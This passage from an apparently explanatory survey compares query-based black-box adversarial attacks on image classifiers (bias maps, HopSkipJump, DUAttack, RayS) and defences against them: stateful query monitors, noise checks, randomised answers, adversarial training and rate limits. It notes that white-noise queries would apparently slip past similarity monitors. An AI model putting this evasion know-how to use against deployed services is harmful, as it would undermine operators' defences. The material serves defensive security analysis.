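An attacker has to learn a bias map only once, so with enough pictures to alter, the map takes fewer queries in total than these attacks. The MNIST maps took ten million queries. At 1,000 queries per digit, HopSkipJump would use that many on 10,000 digits, the size of MNIST's test set. The CIFAR-10 maps took one million queries, which HopSkipJump would use on 1,000 pictures at the same rate.

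The results are too different for the break-even point to mean much, however:

| Attack on handwritten digits | Queries | Chosen-label success | L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias maps at a weight of 0.8 | 10 million, once, for ten targets | 13% | About 11 |
| DUAttack | About 500,000, once, for each target | 40.5% | 4.7 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,000 for each digit | 50% | 3.3 |
| HopSkipJump | 20,000 for each digit | 50% | 2.0 |

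*The classifiers differ. HopSkipJump's success is 50% because the distances are medians.*

An L2 change of 3.3 corresponds to a blending weight of about 0.23, at which Borji and Lin's maps had no measurable effect on real digits. An attacker with a million digits to alter would save many queries by using the maps, but would get washed-out pictures that mostly keep their labels. DUAttack is a more serious alternative for large numbers of pictures, since it uses fewer queries than HopSkipJump once the attacker has more than about 500 digits for the same target, although its changes are larger.

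A pattern made in advance also helps an attacker who can't query the classifier during the attack or doesn't have time for thousands of queries. All universal patterns, including bias maps, have this advantage.

### Monitors that look for related queries

HopSkipJump's queries are nearly identical copies of one picture, so a defender can look for similar queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced a monitor that stores past queries and uses a trained network to recognise similar ones. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes such monitors as sharing a way of summarising each picture, a store of past summaries and a threshold for how similar two pictures may be. They may also detect an attacker training a substitute network as Papernot and colleagues did, because each round sends slightly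 shifted versions of earlier pictures.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), which also appeared in the HardBeat tests, made the comparison fast enough for millions of queries. It stores a few short codes for each picture instead of the segments. It compares pictures across all accounts, so spreading queries over several accounts doesn't help an attacker. It detected most of the tested attacks after two to six queries, and the Boundary Attack after fewer than 40 on average. When the system rejected flagged queries, the success rate of attackers who kept trying was 0%, compared with 78% to 100% under the 2019 monitor.

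False alarms are the main drawback for ordinary users. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that harmless pictures can also be unexpectedly similar, and frames from a security camera are one example. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, added a second check, which looks for patterns in the classifier's scores over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores follow a pattern, while the scores for camera frames should not. The defender can see these scores even if users get only labels. In the paper's tests, the system detected every attack with a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% detection and 42% false alarms for an earlier monitor. Even 6% could be a burden for a service whose traffic is almost all harmless.

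Attackers have defeated several published monitors, including Blacklight, by adapting to them, so the 0% success rate applies only to the attacks that Li and colleagues tested.

### Would white noise stand out?

The monitors were designed to detect near-copies, so we can only infer how well they would detect the queries for a bias map. A monitor that only checks for similar pictures would probably miss these queries, because two independent white-noise images of MNIST size differ by an L2 distance of about 11, roughly as much as pictures of two different digits. Lee and colleagues' second check would have nothing to detect either, since the attacker doesn't use earlier answers to choose later queries.

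A much simpler check should catch the noise images, because each one looks unlike any normal input. In a handwritten digit, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values and about an eighth of the picture is ink. In white noise, neighbouring pixels are unrelated and the average brightness is almost always between 0.47 and 0.53. A service could test for this without storing any queries. The labels would look odd too, since Borji and Lin's network labelled 92% of the noise "8".

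Noise built from Gabor wavelets or by an autoencoder would be harder to spot, because it shares some of the structure of real pictures. The autoencoder maps also needed only about 100 images, too few to stand out. But the attacker would need suitable pictures to build such noise.

Chen and colleagues suggest another defence that might help here, which is to return an "unknown" label when the classifier has low confidence. This would put a gap between the classes and make their boundaries harder to search. It would also withhold class labels from a bias-map attacker, provided that the classifier has low confidence on noise. Neural networks can assign high confidence to meaningless inputs, so a separate check for noise may be more reliable.

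### Randomised inputs and answers

A defender can also make the answers less predictable. Chen and colleagues tested region-based classification, in which the defender draws random points around the submitted picture, classifies each one and returns the most common label. Each answer therefore requires many classifications.

The defence gave weak protection against HopSkipJump. On MNIST, the attack succeeded on 82% of digits within an L∞ distance of 0.3 after 2,000 queries, and on 93% within an L2 distance of 3. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box attack designed for this kind of defence. Random answers near the boundary make the binary search less accurate, so Chen and colleagues had to use a coarser one, but averaging many answers removes much of the randomness.

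Averaging should protect bias maps in the same way. The gradient formula for Gaussian noise also holds for a classifier that answers partly at random, as it does for inconsistent human observers. Randomness mostly increases the number of queries needed.

For rare labels, though, the increase could be large. Suppose a service replaced 1% of its answers with a random digit. Among ten million noise images, about 10,000 would get the label "1" by chance, compared with about 320 that the network itself labelled "1". By the rough calculation used earlier, the map's correlation with the true template would fall from 0.94 to about 0.44, and restoring it would take about 32 times as many queries. The map for "8" would hardly change. With this defence, ordinary users would get nearly one more wrong answer in every hundred.

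### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, in which the defender trains the network on altered pictures, reduces attacks' success rates much more than randomisation does. On an MNIST network trained this way, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11% of digits with 50,000 queries at an L∞ limit of 0.3, and a white-box attack succeeded on 7.4%. On CIFAR-10, GuidedRay's targeted success rate within 5,000 queries was 5.7% against an adversarially trained network, compared with 81% against an ordinary one.

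Adversarially trained networks remain vulnerable to untargeted attacks. DPAttack fooled them on 21% of CIFAR-10 images and 48.5% of ImageNet images within 1,000 queries. Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on unaltered images. The two best-known versions in the table below were 85% to 87% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 95% for Yuan and colleagues' ordinary network, although its design was different.

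Chen and Gu used RayS to check five versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They allowed up to 40,000 queries per picture and an L∞ limit of 0.031, or about 8 levels. PGD is a standard white-box attack that follows the network's gradients:

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 54.0% |
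| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9% | 60.1% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 46.9% |

The last three methods looked better than the first two under PGD but did worse under RayS, even though RayS uses only labels. Chen and Gu attribute this to PGD's reliance on a loss calculated from the network's scores, which can be a poor guide to an image's distance from the boundary. RayS measures that distance directly. A defence that mainly confuses gradient-based attacks may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who never uses gradients.

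The effect of adversarial training on bias maps is harder to predict, because the training makes a network more stable around real pictures, while the maps depend on how the network labels noise around grey.

### Query limits

A service can also limit how many queries it answers. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, the attacks would take very different amounts of time:

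| Attack | Queries | Time at 1,800 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| DPAttack on a commercial service, one picture | About 20 | Under 1 second |
| HopSkipJump, one digit | 1,000 | 33 seconds |
| GuidedRay, one picture | 5,000 | 3 minutes |
| Bias maps for CIFAR-10 | 1 million | 9 hours |
| Bias maps for MNIST | 10 million | 4 days |
| Decision-BADGE, one untargeted pattern | 80 million | 31 days |

A limit on query speed alone delays even the largest of these attacks by only a month. A limit on total queries is more effective against patterns made in advance. At 1,000 queries a day, the MNIST maps would take 27 years, but an attacker using DPAttack could still alter about 50 pictures a day. Such a limit would also hinder customers with many pictures to classify, and it fails if attackers can easily open more accounts, as Li and colleagues assume they can.
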